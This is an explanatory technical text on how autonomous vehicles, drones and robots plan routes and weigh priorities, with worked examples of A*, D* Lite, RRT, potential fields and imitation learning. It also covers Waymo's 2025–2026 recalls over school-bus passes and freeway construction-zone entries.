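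In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a new model of a careful human driver developed with Delft University of Technology. It can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, as well as one who brakes or swerves at the last moment. This addresses Koopman's main objection in principle, but Waymo's announcement includes no result for Santa Monica. A comparison that started before the girl came into view would be a fairer test of the car than the 14 mph figure.

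### Agreed manoeuvres in the air, judgement at sea

Aircraft can avoid some of this guesswork by coordinating their manoeuvres. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. Typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. After a 5 s delay, each aircraft, moving at 1,500 feet per minute, takes 20 s to get 500 feet from its original height. ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft, can also command turns, which suits drones that climb slowly.

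Coordination works only if both aircraft take part and follow the instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, and 71 people died. One crew had followed their TCAS instruction to descend, while the other had obeyed a controller's order to descend instead of their TCAS instruction to climb.

On 16 October 2025, a weather balloon from the company WindBorne hit the windscreen of a United Airlines Boeing 737 at about 36,000 feet over Utah. The captain suffered cuts, and the aircraft landed safely. WindBorne's balloons steer by changing height to catch different winds, which is far too slow to avoid an imminent collision. The company said afterwards that its balloons would spend less time between 30,000 and 40,000 feet, and that it was working on using live flight data to keep them away from aircraft.

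Ships follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, which assign roles but leave much of the timing to the crew. When two powered vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard. When they cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other must initially keep its course and speed. A constant-velocity forecast for that second vessel is therefore right as long as its crew follow the rule. The regulations also require changes of course to be large enough for the other crew to notice, which makes the next forecast easier.

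Software has difficulty with phrases such as "in ample time" and "good seamanship", which have no numbers attached. Two ships 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots have six minutes before they meet. A designer might program an unmanned give-way ship to turn with four minutes left, while the officer on the other ship expects it to turn with five left. If the officer concludes that the unmanned ship will not act, the regulations allow the officer to manoeuvre, and the two ships may then turn into each other's path. A fixed threshold also cannot suit both the open sea and a crowded strait.

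Reuters reported in August 2025 that, during a US Navy test off California, one unmanned boat stalled and another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. A person familiar with the matter blamed software failures and human error. The public account does not show whether the moving boat failed to detect the other or expected it to keep going. Under the regulations, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre must display two black balls by day or two red lights at night, but a boat that has just stalled may not have done so yet, so the boat behind has to react to the measured loss of speed.

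## Errors in planning and replanning a route

A planner can fail even when the sensor data, position estimate and forecasts are all correct, because it has limited time to find a route and uses a simplified model of what the vehicle can do.

### A* search on a small cost map

Many route planners use A* ("A star"), a method that finds the cheapest path through a road network or a grid of cells. For each cell n that it reaches, A* calculates

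f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. A* repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest f and calculates the cost of moving on to each of its neighbours. It stops when it picks the goal.

In this cost map, each number is the price of entering a cell, and the vehicle can move up, down, left or right.

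| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Start (1) | 5 | 1 | Goal (1) |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Every cell costs at least 1 to enter, so the number of moves left to the goal can serve as h. From the start, B2 has g = 5 and h = 2, so f = 7. A1 and A3 both have g = 1 and h = 4, so f = 5, and A* tries them before B2. If it begins with A3, f rises to 6 at B3, and the search turns to A1. From there, f stays at 5 along the top row and to the goal. This route costs 5, compared with 7 for the direct one through B2.

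A* always returns the lowest-cost route if h never overestimates the remaining cost. Engineers sometimes multiply h by a constant to speed up the search, which removes this guarantee. Tripling h here gives B2 a score of 5 + 6 = 11 and A1 a score of 1 + 12 = 13, so A* returns the route through B2, which costs 7.

The lowest-weight route is only as good as the weights assigned to the map, and setting them means balancing traffic rules against hazards. The vehicle must also be able to follow the route. *RAIBO-Wagon* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how planners can fail to ensure this for a four-legged robot that tows a wagon. A* commonly treats the robot as a circle when checking for collisions. The wagon is 1.4 m long and 0.7 m wide, so a circle around it alone has a diameter of about 1.6 m and rules out many gaps that the wagon could pass through. A circle around the robot alone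 allows turns in which the wagon hits something.

### Repairing a plan after new sensor data

Suppose the vehicle has reached B1 when its sensors detect that something is blocking C1. Most of the map has not changed, so instead of running A* again from scratch, the vehicle can use D* Lite, a method from 2002 that reuses earlier work. D* Lite searches backwards from the goal and stores the cost of reaching the goal from each cell. Before the blockage, the cost from B1 was 3. The best route is now through B2, with a cost of 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

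The blockage changes the stored costs of only C1, A1, A2 and B1. D* Lite recalculates only the affected costs it needs to determine the route from the vehicle's current position. This saves little computation on a 12-cell map, but a 24 m by 24 m map with 5 cm cells has 230,400 cells. The method works well because sensors mostly detect changes near the vehicle, which don't affect the costs of cells nearer the goal. A change close to the goal can affect most of the map, and the repair may then take as long as a new search.

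The vehicle's full route totals 9, including the two moves already made, whereas going through B2 from the start would have totaled 7. The top row had the lowest total on the map the vehicle had at the time, so choosing it was not a planning error.

### Random sampling and short horizons

A grid becomes impractical when the planner must also consider heading, speed or the angle of a trailer, because each extra quantity multiplies the number of cells. A rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) does not need a grid. The software picks a random point, finds the nearest point already in the tree, and grows a short branch from there towards the random point if the branch would not hit an obstacle. It repeats this until a branch reaches the goal.

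RRT has difficulty finding routes through narrow gaps. Suppose the tree can only get through a doorway if a random point falls in a region that makes up 0.1% of the map. After 1,000 points, there is a 37% chance that none has landed there, and after 3,000 points the chance is still 5%. If time runs out, the failed search does not show whether the route is impossible or the points happened to miss that region. Two runs on the same map may also produce different routes.

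In short-horizon optimisation, a vehicle plans only the next few seconds, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. The wagon robot does this twice a second. A* supplies a waypoint 3 m ahead, and a neural network proposes 256 three-second command sequences. The software predicts how the robot and wagon would move under each sequence and improves the best ones over ten rounds.

This kind of optimisation starts from a guess, and its result may stay close to that guess. In simulation, Yang and colleagues compared starting from the network's proposals with a common alternative, starting from the previous plan. On the hardest corridor course, with 200 runs for each method, the same optimiser succeeded in 72.5% of runs when it started from the network's proposals and 29.5% when it started from its own previous plan.

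A planner with a short horizon can also miss a collision just beyond it. A car at 29 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay takes about 5.3 s to stop. After 3 s it is still moving at 14 m/s, so a 3 s plan could be free of collisions but end with the car just short of a wall at that speed. Designers can prevent this by requiring every plan to end with a stop in space known to be free.

### Trapped in a U-shaped wall

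A force planner, also known as a potential-field planner, calculates an attractive force towards the goal and a repulsive force from each obstacle, and moves the vehicle in the direction of their sum. It does not search for a path, and the calculation is very fast.

Suppose a robot is heading towards a goal on the far side of a U-shaped wall, with the open end of the U facing the robot. The goal attracts it with a constant force of 1, and each wall repels it with a force of 1/d², where d is the distance in metres. The robot enters the U and stops 1 m from the back wall, where the two forces cancel. If it drifts sideways, the nearer side wall pushes it back to the middle. If the side walls are 3 m long, the robot has to retreat 2 m to get out, but the net force pulls it forwards the whole way. It therefore stays there permanently, although its sensors have measured every wall correctly.

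A* would find the way around, because it compares whole routes and can include moves away from the goal. Designers therefore often use a search to plan the route and use forces only for small adjustments.

Newer planners can get trapped in a similar way. *CovNav* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot that searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a bed. Each object it detects raises or lowers the value of the area around it, depending on how likely a bed is to be nearby, and visited areas lose value. The robot heads for the most valuable place on the edge of the explored area. If it cannot get there, it may keep trying, because the penalty on visited areas discourages it from backing out.

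The team sorted the failed searches in three sets of simulated homes:

| Cause of failure | Gibson homes | HM3D v1 homes | HM3D v2 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 45.5% | 52.3% | 48.8% |
| Navigation traps | 35.2% | 28.5% | 30.0% |
| Inference | 19.3% | 19.2% | 21.2% |

"Inference" covers wrong conclusions about where an object is likely to be. The percentages are shares of failures, not of all searches. The robot failed in 17.6% of Gibson searches and 39.6% of HM3D v1 searches. Traps therefore ended roughly 6% of all searches in Gibson and 11% in HM3D v1, even though they made up a smaller share of failures in HM3D v1. These figures are approximate because the team left out an unstated number of failures that it considered anomalous. They also come from a simulator and do not measure failure rates in deployed vehicles.

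### Switching between nearly equal routes

Suppose a vehicle replans once a second and can choose between two routes with true costs of 100 and 101. Each cost estimate has a new random error, equally likely to be any value from −2 to +2. The route with the higher true cost then has the lower estimate in about 28% of comparisons, and the vehicle's choice changes from one second to the next about 40% of the time.

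A vehicle that replans as it drives may keep switching between two routes. This does no harm while the vehicle is still far from the point where the routes separate, such as a junction 5 km away. But a rover that keeps switching between passing to the left and to the right of a boulder 20 m ahead may drive into the boulder.

A switching penalty prevents repeated route changes. The software changes route only if the other route's estimated cost is lower by more than a set amount. The errors can make the higher-cost route's estimate lower by at most 3 (99 against 102), so with a penalty of 3, a vehicle on the lower-cost route never leaves it. A vehicle that starts on the higher-cost route has a one-in-eight chance of switching each second, and it doesn't switch back.

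A penalty of 20 would also stop the switching, but the vehicle would stay in a traffic jam that added 10 to the cost of its route. Real errors rarely have a sharp limit, so a moderate penalty makes unnecessary switches rare but does not eliminate them. If the road is blocked, the vehicle should change routes regardless of the penalty.

### Plans that arrive too late

A vehicle keeps moving while its software plans a path. A car that recognises an object 60 m ahead at 29 m/s can steer around it with a sideways acceleration of 1.6 m/s². If the planner needs another 0.5 s, the car travels a further 14.5 m, and the same manoeuvre requires about 3.5 m/s², which may be too much for a wet road. If the software also assumes that the car is still where it was when planning began, the planned path starts 14.5 m behind the car.

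A planner can correct for the car's movement during the computation by starting the new plan from the car's expected position when the computation ends. Until then, the controller follows the previous plan. This does not correct for unexpected movements by other road users. For example, a pedestrian who steps off the kerb at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m in half a second.

A time limit on planning keeps plans from arriving late, but it can prevent the planner from finding a route. Yang and colleagues tested Hybrid A*, which searches over motions that the vehicle can physically make, on their wagon robot. It failed to get through the narrowest passage in all five trials, while their own planner succeeded in all five. They attribute the failures to a coarse map, a simplified model of the wagon and a fixed waypoint, and say that more computing time could in principle have resolved each problem. The results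 are only modest evidence against Hybrid A*, because the team ran just five trials on one course and did its own setup of Hybrid A*.

More computation does not always produce a better plan. *NavWAM* (Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier planner that predicts the camera view after each possible motion and picks the motion whose view best matches a photograph of the goal. Increasing the number of candidate motions from 8 to 120 raised the computing time per action from 26 s to 234 s on a powerful graphics processor, but hardly improved the accuracy of the routes.

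### Small errors that compound

A learned planner can be much faster, because most of the computation happens in advance. In imitation learning, engineers train a neural network on recordings of an expert driver to give the expert's action for each situation. But the recordings mostly show situations that a good driver gets into. If the expert always stays within 20 cm of the lane centre, the network has no examples of how to recover from 50 cm. A small steering error can take the car that far out, where another error is more likely and may be larger.

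Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose a trip has T steps, each mistake-free step costs nothing, and the worst possible step costs 1. In situations that the expert would encounter, the network makes a mistake with probability ε. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and pays 1 for every remaining step. Adding this up over all the steps at which the first mistake could occur gives at most

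ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell's general bound on the expected loss over T decisions is εT², where ε is the error rate per decision. It also allows for mistakes that cluster near the start. If ε is one in 10,000 and the car makes ten decisions a second, the bound rises from 1 for a 10 s drive to 100 for a 100 s drive. If the car recovered immediately from each mistake, the expected loss would be only εT, or 0.1 for the longer drive. Most real systems presumably fall in between.

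Corrective training data can bring a network closer to the lower figure. In a method that Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published in 2011, the network drives, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action, and engineers retrain it on the old and new data. After several rounds, the training data include the network's own mistakes and how to recover from them. The main term of the bound becomes uεT, where u is the largest number of bad steps that one mistake can lead to if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within five bad steps, the bound for the 100 s drive falls from 100 to 0.5. This assumes that ε stays the same, although it now has to cover the harder situations that the network gets into.

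The method helps little when a mistake is irreversible, because u can then be as large as T. Yang and colleagues give the example of a poor command that can leave the wagon at an angle from which a collision is unavoidable. Collecting the data is also risky, because a flawed network has to drive. Engineers can reduce the risk by using a simulator, or by mounting extra cameras to the left and right of a car's centre and labelling their images with the steering that would bring the car back.

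Another remedy is to check the network's proposals before carrying them out. In two scenes from the wagon robot's outdoor tests, the wagon would have hit an obstacle if the robot had followed the network alone. The optimiser predicted the wagon's motion and corrected the commands.

Azuma and colleagues documented a compounding error on a real robot. Their network takes the current camera image and a photograph of the goal, and outputs a short series of movements and a prediction of what the camera will show afterwards. The robot reached the goal in 19 of 24 indoor runs with no moving obstacles (79%, 95% confidence interval about 60% to 91%). It drifted away in three runs and collided in two.

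In one failed run, the predictions matched the camera images for the first eight steps. By step 12 the robot had turned too far left, probably because of wheel friction. From this unfamiliar view, the network predicted a future scene that did not fit the surroundings, and its next movements matched that wrong prediction. The robot drifted further and collided. The initial error was probably mechanical, so the failure was only partly an imitation error, but the network made it worse in the way Ross and Bagnell's worst case describes.

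Software could have detected the excess turn by comparing the commanded movement with the actual one. The system in *LG-VLN* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison by estimating the robot's movement from successive images, and it treats a mismatch as a sign of failure. Even with this check, the system completed only 21.3% of 550 simulated trips that required it to follow written directions.

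### Planners that use language models

Large language models can add general knowledge to a plan, such as the fact that beds are usually near wardrobes. The robot in Wu and colleagues' study queries a small model about whether the object it is looking for is likely to be near one it has detected. The model can answer directly in 0.18 s or generate step-by-step reasoning in 2.4 s. A car at 29 m/s would travel 70 m in the longer time. Using the slow mode for every question raised the success rate in one set of simulated homes from 51.5% to 64.2%, while using it for about one question in eight raised it to 62.8%.

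The software decides when to use the slow mode by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the model's confidence into a set of plausible answers. If the set contains only "yes" or only "no", the robot accepts the quick answer. The method guarantees that the set will include the right answer at a chosen rate, but the team chose a rate of only 50%. The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions, which came from four types of room. The model was sometimes confidently wrong, and in those cases the robot never used the slow mode.

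*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) uses a language model to plan drone flights. The model converts a request into a complete list of commands, such as taking off to 5 m and then moving forward 3 m. Other software carries out the list and calls the model again only if a command fails. Planning before takeoff avoids waiting for the model during the flight unless a command fails, but the plan can go out of date. If the target moves or an obstacle appears, the software does not replan until a command fails. An undetected failure can also disrupt later steps that depend on the failed command.

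A simple runtime monitor, a separate and smaller program that can overrule the main one, checks each movement command against an altitude range and a geographical boundary. It rejects commands that would cross the boundary, but it adjusts altitudes that are out of range. Suppose the upper limit is 30 m, and the plan is to climb to 40 m and then fly over a building 35 m high. The monitor would lower the climb to 30 m, and the next command would send the drone into the building unless another part of the software stopped it. Rejecting the rest of the plan would be safer.

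The team tested 108 requests in a simulator and found three kinds of failure: invalid plans, uncertain or missing detections, and commands that the monitor rejected. They reported no success rates, so the study shows that the design can work but not how often.

### Tracing a fault in modular and end-to-end designs

A modular design separates perception, mapping, planning and control, so investigators can examine what each part passed to the next. The wagon robot completed 34 of 40 outdoor runs, and Yang and colleagues attributed three of the six failures to mapping and three to the local planner. The mapping software ignored the rear half of the lidar's view so that the wagon would not appear as an obstacle. In sharp turns the wagon swung out to the side, and the software then also discarded readings from real obstacles. All three mapping failures happened on the courses with the sharpest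 turns, which supports this explanation.

The other three failures show that a fault does not always begin in the module that fails. The team thinks the planner failed mainly because individual lidar scans had missing or outdated readings, which the planner's networks had never encountered in training. An engineer who knew only that the planner had failed might have tried to improve the wrong component.

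Uysal and colleagues argue for modular design because it makes auditing easier. Their drone logs the model's stated reasons, the commands and the result of each command. An end-to-end network produces no list of commands, so there is no obvious place to check a command against a rule. A language model's stated reasons may not be what produced the plan, but the logged commands are a reliable record.

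The main argument against modular systems is that modules discard information when they pass on a simplified result. *LeCropFollow* (Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small robot that drives between rows of maize. An existing modular system uses a neural network to map where the crop rows probably are, then reduces each map to its most likely point. Where plants are missing, the probability is spread widely and the most likely point means little, but the controller still steers by it. The paper's own system gives the full maps to a learned planner.

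The test site had an 8.7 m gap in the row on one side. The modular system got past it without a collision in one of 15 runs, and the team's system did so in 14 of 15. Both used the same perception network, so the difference came from the later stages. A modular system that used lidar succeeded in eight runs. When the team shortened its planner's horizon to a single step, performance fell almost to the level of the system that used single points, so access to the full maps alone was not enough.

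This evidence is strong but covers only one gap in one field. The advantage almost disappeared over whole rows, where the team's system averaged 5.1 collisions per run and the modular system with the same perception network averaged 5.3. The team's system is also not fully end-to-end, because it keeps a separate perception network and an explicit planning step. The result is evidence against passing on a single point with no measure of uncertainty. A modular system can avoid that, as the research car at Ulm did by passing confidence values from layer to layer.

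The maize study also shows the limits of tracing faults in a learned system. The team sorted collisions by their symptoms. For example, they classed a collision as a perception error when the robot misread the rows and steered little to correct its course. These categories do not identify which part of the learned planner was responsible.

Some end-to-end networks produce extra outputs that investigators can inspect, such as the predicted camera images in Azuma and colleagues' system. Investigators could see from those images the step at which the failed run went wrong. However, the network generates the image and the movements together, and the robot does not need the image to move, so a wrong image alongside a wrong movement does not prove that one caused the other.

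With a modular system, investigators can test an explanation by replaying a recorded drive and substituting the correct value for one module's output. If correcting the heading makes the car slow down for a van on the shoulder, the heading error caused its earlier failure to slow down. With an end-to-end network, they can alter the input, for example by erasing a shadow from the images, and check whether the steering changes. This can show what the network responded to, but it does not identify a part that engineers can replace. Engineers usually have to retrain the network with more examples, then retest situations it used to handle correctly, because retraining can change its behaviour in them.

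## Closed roads, traffic rules and conflicting priorities

Even a planner that always finds the best-scoring path makes bad choices if the scores are wrong. For a road vehicle, the scores reflect at least four aims that often conflict: avoiding collisions, obeying traffic law, making progress, and being courteous to other road users, for example by not forcing them to brake.

### Adding up costs

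One way to balance the aims is to turn each into a number and add them up:

J = w₁R + w₂L + w₃D + w₄I

R is the expected harm from collisions, L the seriousness of any traffic violation, D the delay and I the inconvenience to others. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term counts, and the planner picks the option with the lowest total J.

Suppose a double-parked van blocks a car's lane on a street with a solid centre line, and the oncoming lane is empty. The engineers have set a penalty of 20 for crossing the line and 1 for each second of delay. The car waits if its software predicts that the van will leave within 10 s, but crosses the line if it predicts that the van will stay for an hour. Most people would probably want the car to cross in the second case, but with these weights, a long enough delay can outweigh any violation with a fixed penalty, including violations nobody would accept.

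A similar calculation can take a car into roadworks. Suppose a car is on a motorway at night, and its software estimates a 30% probability that the lane to its right is closed. The penalty for entering a closed lane is 100, so the expected penalty for moving right is 30. Staying in its lane carries a guaranteed penalty of 40 because of another hazard, such as a lorry that has just cut in too close, so the car moves right. It would have stayed in its lane only if the probability of a closure had been above 40%.

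Every part of this planner has worked as designed. If the 30% figure is accurate, the lane is closed in three out of ten such situations, so a large fleet will regularly drive into closures.

The outcome also depends on which options the planner compares. Slowing down early might carry a penalty of 10 for the delay and 5 for the added risk of a rear-end collision. It would score better than both other options and give the sensors more time to detect cones, but the planner can choose it only if the software generates it as a candidate.

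### Ranking the rules

Alternatively, engineers can rank the rules. The planner keeps only the options that break the top rule least, then chooses among those by the next rule, and so on. If staying out of closed lanes ranks above avoiding the other hazard, the car in the example stays where it is and incurs the penalty of 40. A very large weight has much the same effect. With a penalty of 10,000 for entering a closed lane, the car would stay out whenever the probability that the lane is closed exceeded 0.4%.

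Ranking can also make the error worse. Designers will almost certainly put avoiding collisions first. Suppose the lorry adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, and the sensors have detected nobody in the lane to the right. A planner that follows a strict ranking will then move the car into that lane to avoid the risk, even if it is certain that the lane is closed. To prevent this, the planner has to treat the closure itself as a sign of collision risk, because there may be a road crew farther along.

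A rule against entering closed lanes also requires a yes-or-no answer, but the software has only a probability that a lane is closed. If the threshold is 50%, the car treats a lane with a 30% probability of closure as open, so the rule's priority has no effect. If the threshold is 20%, the car stays out of that lane, but seven out of ten lanes it avoids at that probability are open.

Strict ranking can also leave a car stuck. If obeying the law ranks above making progress, the car behind the van never crosses the line. Engineers can write exceptions or have the software treat small differences as ties. But if collision risks below one in a million count as zero, estimates of 0.9 and 1.1 in a million lead to different choices, and a car whose estimate fluctuates around the limit may keep switching between them. Engineers can also combine the two methods by ranking a few groups of rules and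 adding up penalties within each group.

### Moving off from a school bus

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has swung out its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. They must wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded back. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on too early.

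NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its cars to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A car yielding to a school bus might calculate that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. Earlier software had the same feature without this problem, which first appeared in the release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do, and Waymo installed it widely in mid-September.

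Waymo does not give its weights, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 30 to driving on before the bus retracts its stop arm, and 100 to blocking a bus that is trying to leave. If the old prediction method gives a 10% chance that the bus is trying to leave, the expected penalty for waiting is 10 and the car waits. If the new method gives 40%, the expected penalty for waiting is 40 and the car drives on, though neither assigned penalty has changed. The penalty for driving on was always too low, but this did no harm while the forecast probabilities stayed low. The new method might be more accurate on average, so a test that scored only the forecasts would not reveal the problem.

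In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo detected this through its own monitoring. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

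The recall, which Waymo filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the behaviour, but it knew of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. After the correction, the cars no longer prioritise getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. This ranking could cause a problem if an ambulance came up behind a car waiting for a school bus. A human driver might edge aside, but a car that followed the ranking strictly would stay stopped.

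BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, at least five of them after Waymo had told the district that it had fixed the software. In one of the 19, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the later passes may have involved cars without the update, since Waymo took 12 days to install it across the fleet.

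The recall addressed one cause of illegal passes, but the regulator was interested in all of them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, describes an investigation into how the cars perform around stopped school buses and how well they can follow the laws about them. A car can break those laws, for example, because it detects the stop arm too late or because a person misleads it. In one Austin case, a remote worker gave a car the wrong answer, an error that changing the planner's priorities would not prevent.

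In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. According to The Straits Times, the query covers nearly 3,000 cars.

That majority is weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and roughly nine school months passed between the end of the update and the query. If the correction had cut the monthly rate of violations by three-quarters, and the number of cars had stayed the same, about 53% of the incidents would still have happened after it. The later violations show that the correction was incomplete. Measuring how much it helped would require knowing how often the cars encountered stopped school buses before and after it.

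### Into freeway roadworks

In November 2025, Waymo added freeway trips to its robotaxi service in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. In April 2026, six of its robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into closed construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. NHTSA recall report 26E035 lists one case on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures.

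On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

The recall report gives two possible causes for the Bay Area entries: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It doesn't identify those hazards or state how many cars had each problem.

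The two causes call for different corrections. In the example with the lorry, where the software put the probability of a closure at 30%, raising the penalty from 100 to 150 would have kept the car out. If the software had failed to detect most of the cones and put the probability at 1%, the penalty would have needed to exceed 4,000, and the car would then have avoided almost any lane with a stray cone beside it. Better recognition alone is not enough either, because if the other hazard carried a penalty of 120 and the closure penalty stayed at 100, the car would enter the closed lane even with the probability of a closure at 100%.

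In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a ride in May in which lanes merged, one lane disappeared and other cars were "all over the place". He recalled seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that the car then sped up. His account is consistent with a planner that gave too much weight to merging traffic, but a passenger cannot tell how the planner reached its decision.

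Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. In the first version of the recall report, which NHTSA dates 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols". It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by the second version of the report, on 2 July, it had updated every affected car. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more priority over other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may already be in a construction zone.

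Slowing down limits the harm when the rest of the remedy fails. A car at 11 m/s (25 mph) can stop in about 16 m, compared with 85 m at 29 m/s. Slowing was not enough in San Antonio, where a Waymo car slowed for floodwater but did not stop.

Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and gave its remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered one.

### Maps, closure data and signs

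A car can estimate whether a lane is closed from a stored map, closure reports and sensor data. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that Level 4 cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, and that a sudden change to the road can make the map differ from what the sensors detect. But a closure usually leaves the lane, its markings and its surface in place, so software that compares the map with the road may find that almost everything matches.

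The 30% in the example could arise if one motorway lane in 100 is closed at night, and the cones and signs that the car has detected are 42 times as likely beside a closed lane as beside an open one. The odds of a closure are then 42 to 99, a probability of about 30%.

Live closure data can greatly change this result. Suppose a data feed lists the lane as closed, and 80% of its listings are right. The odds of a closure are then 4 to 1 before the car detects anything. The same cones and signs raise them to 168 to 1, a probability of 99.4%, so the expected penalty for entering is about 99 and the car stays out.

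But suppose the feed normally lists 90% of closures and has missed this one. If the software treats a missing entry as evidence that the lane is open, the probability of a closure starts at about 0.1%. The same cones and signs then raise it to 4%, and the expected penalty for entering falls to 4. The feed would prevent most entries into closed lanes but make the car more likely to enter unlisted ones. Designers can avoid this by using the feed only to raise the probability of a closure.

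Closure data is most useful to the route planner, which can remove a closed ramp from its graph before the car approaches, so the car doesn't have to recognise a sign. Since the Phoenix roadworks were planned in advance, an accurate schedule might have kept all six cars away. A schedule helps less when a crew starts early, works late or moves along the road. The schedule also has to identify the closed lane, because a car can't determine which lane to avoid from an entry that covers the whole road.

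Update delay also matters, because a car at 29 m/s travels about 17 km between updates if a feed refreshes every ten minutes. A closure that stays on the map after the road has reopened also sends cars on needless detours, and an expired temporary speed limit can leave a car driving far below the speed of the traffic around it.

When the stored data is wrong, the car depends on signs and cones. The software has to match a ramp-closure sign with the correct ramp, which is difficult where two exits are close together, and a crew may forget to cover the sign when work stops. US guidance allows gaps of up to 130 feet (40 m) between cones along a closed lane where the speed limit is 65 mph. A row of cones that far apart is mostly empty space on a free-space map, so a planner that checks only for collisions can find a path between two of them. To prevent this, the software has to join the cones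 into a line that the car may not cross. If it does this too readily, it wrongly treats a few cones left near the road as a barrier.

A fleet can also share what one car detects. Waymo's entries came in groups, with five in one day in Phoenix and seven in one day in the Bay Area. If the cars in a group entered the same closure, a prompt warning after the first entry might have kept the others out. But a car can't report a closure it hasn't recognised, so the warning may have to come from a passenger, the police or a remote worker.

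### California's ban and a third recall

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a French version of a Reuters report on Waymo's new recall filing, counts 11 entries since 1 October 2026. Rivers places eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. On 6 November, Waymo had changed the approved limits on where its cars operate, to reduce their exposure to closed freeway lanes. The three later entries were in lanes that crews had marked with cones.

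California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from all California freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, presumably the three from 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says the cars entered on "separate occasions", which fits the other accounts if they arrived at different times that day.

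The DMV also cited a Waymo car that tried to pass police who were creating a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars hold back all the traffic behind them. According to Rivers, the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A traffic break moves and needs no cones or signs, so it would not have appeared on a map or a list of roadworks.

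The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo halted driverless freeway trips across the US the following week but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 for closed freeway lanes, along with a separate recall for the car that moved off after losing sight of a police officer. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, which appears to be the whole fleet, including both fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the fault described as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the words to the DMV, but his link leads to the recall filing. If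 they come from the filing, Waymo's cars again had trouble both detecting closures and responding to them.

By 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. In the meantime, it relied on keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

| Response | Closed-lane entries afterwards |
|---|---|
| April 2026: temporary limits on freeway driving, then better awareness of closures | Seven on 18 May |
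| June: new software, changes to operations, more remote assistance | Eight from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November: change to where the cars may operate | Three on 9 November |
| 11 November and after: ban in California, then a halt to driverless freeway trips nationwide | None reported by 30 November |

The table does not prove that the June remedy had no effect. Waymo's cars made 13 reported entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts can't be turned into rates without the distance the cars drove on freeways or the number of closures they met. By the autumn, Waymo had more cars and had extended freeway service to Miami and Austin. The June recall also covered only the fifth-generation system, so any entries by sixth-generation cars would be little evidence of whether that remedy worked. Still, the November incidents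 show that the problem had not gone away. The DMV noted that they came after corrective action and despite an earlier restriction.

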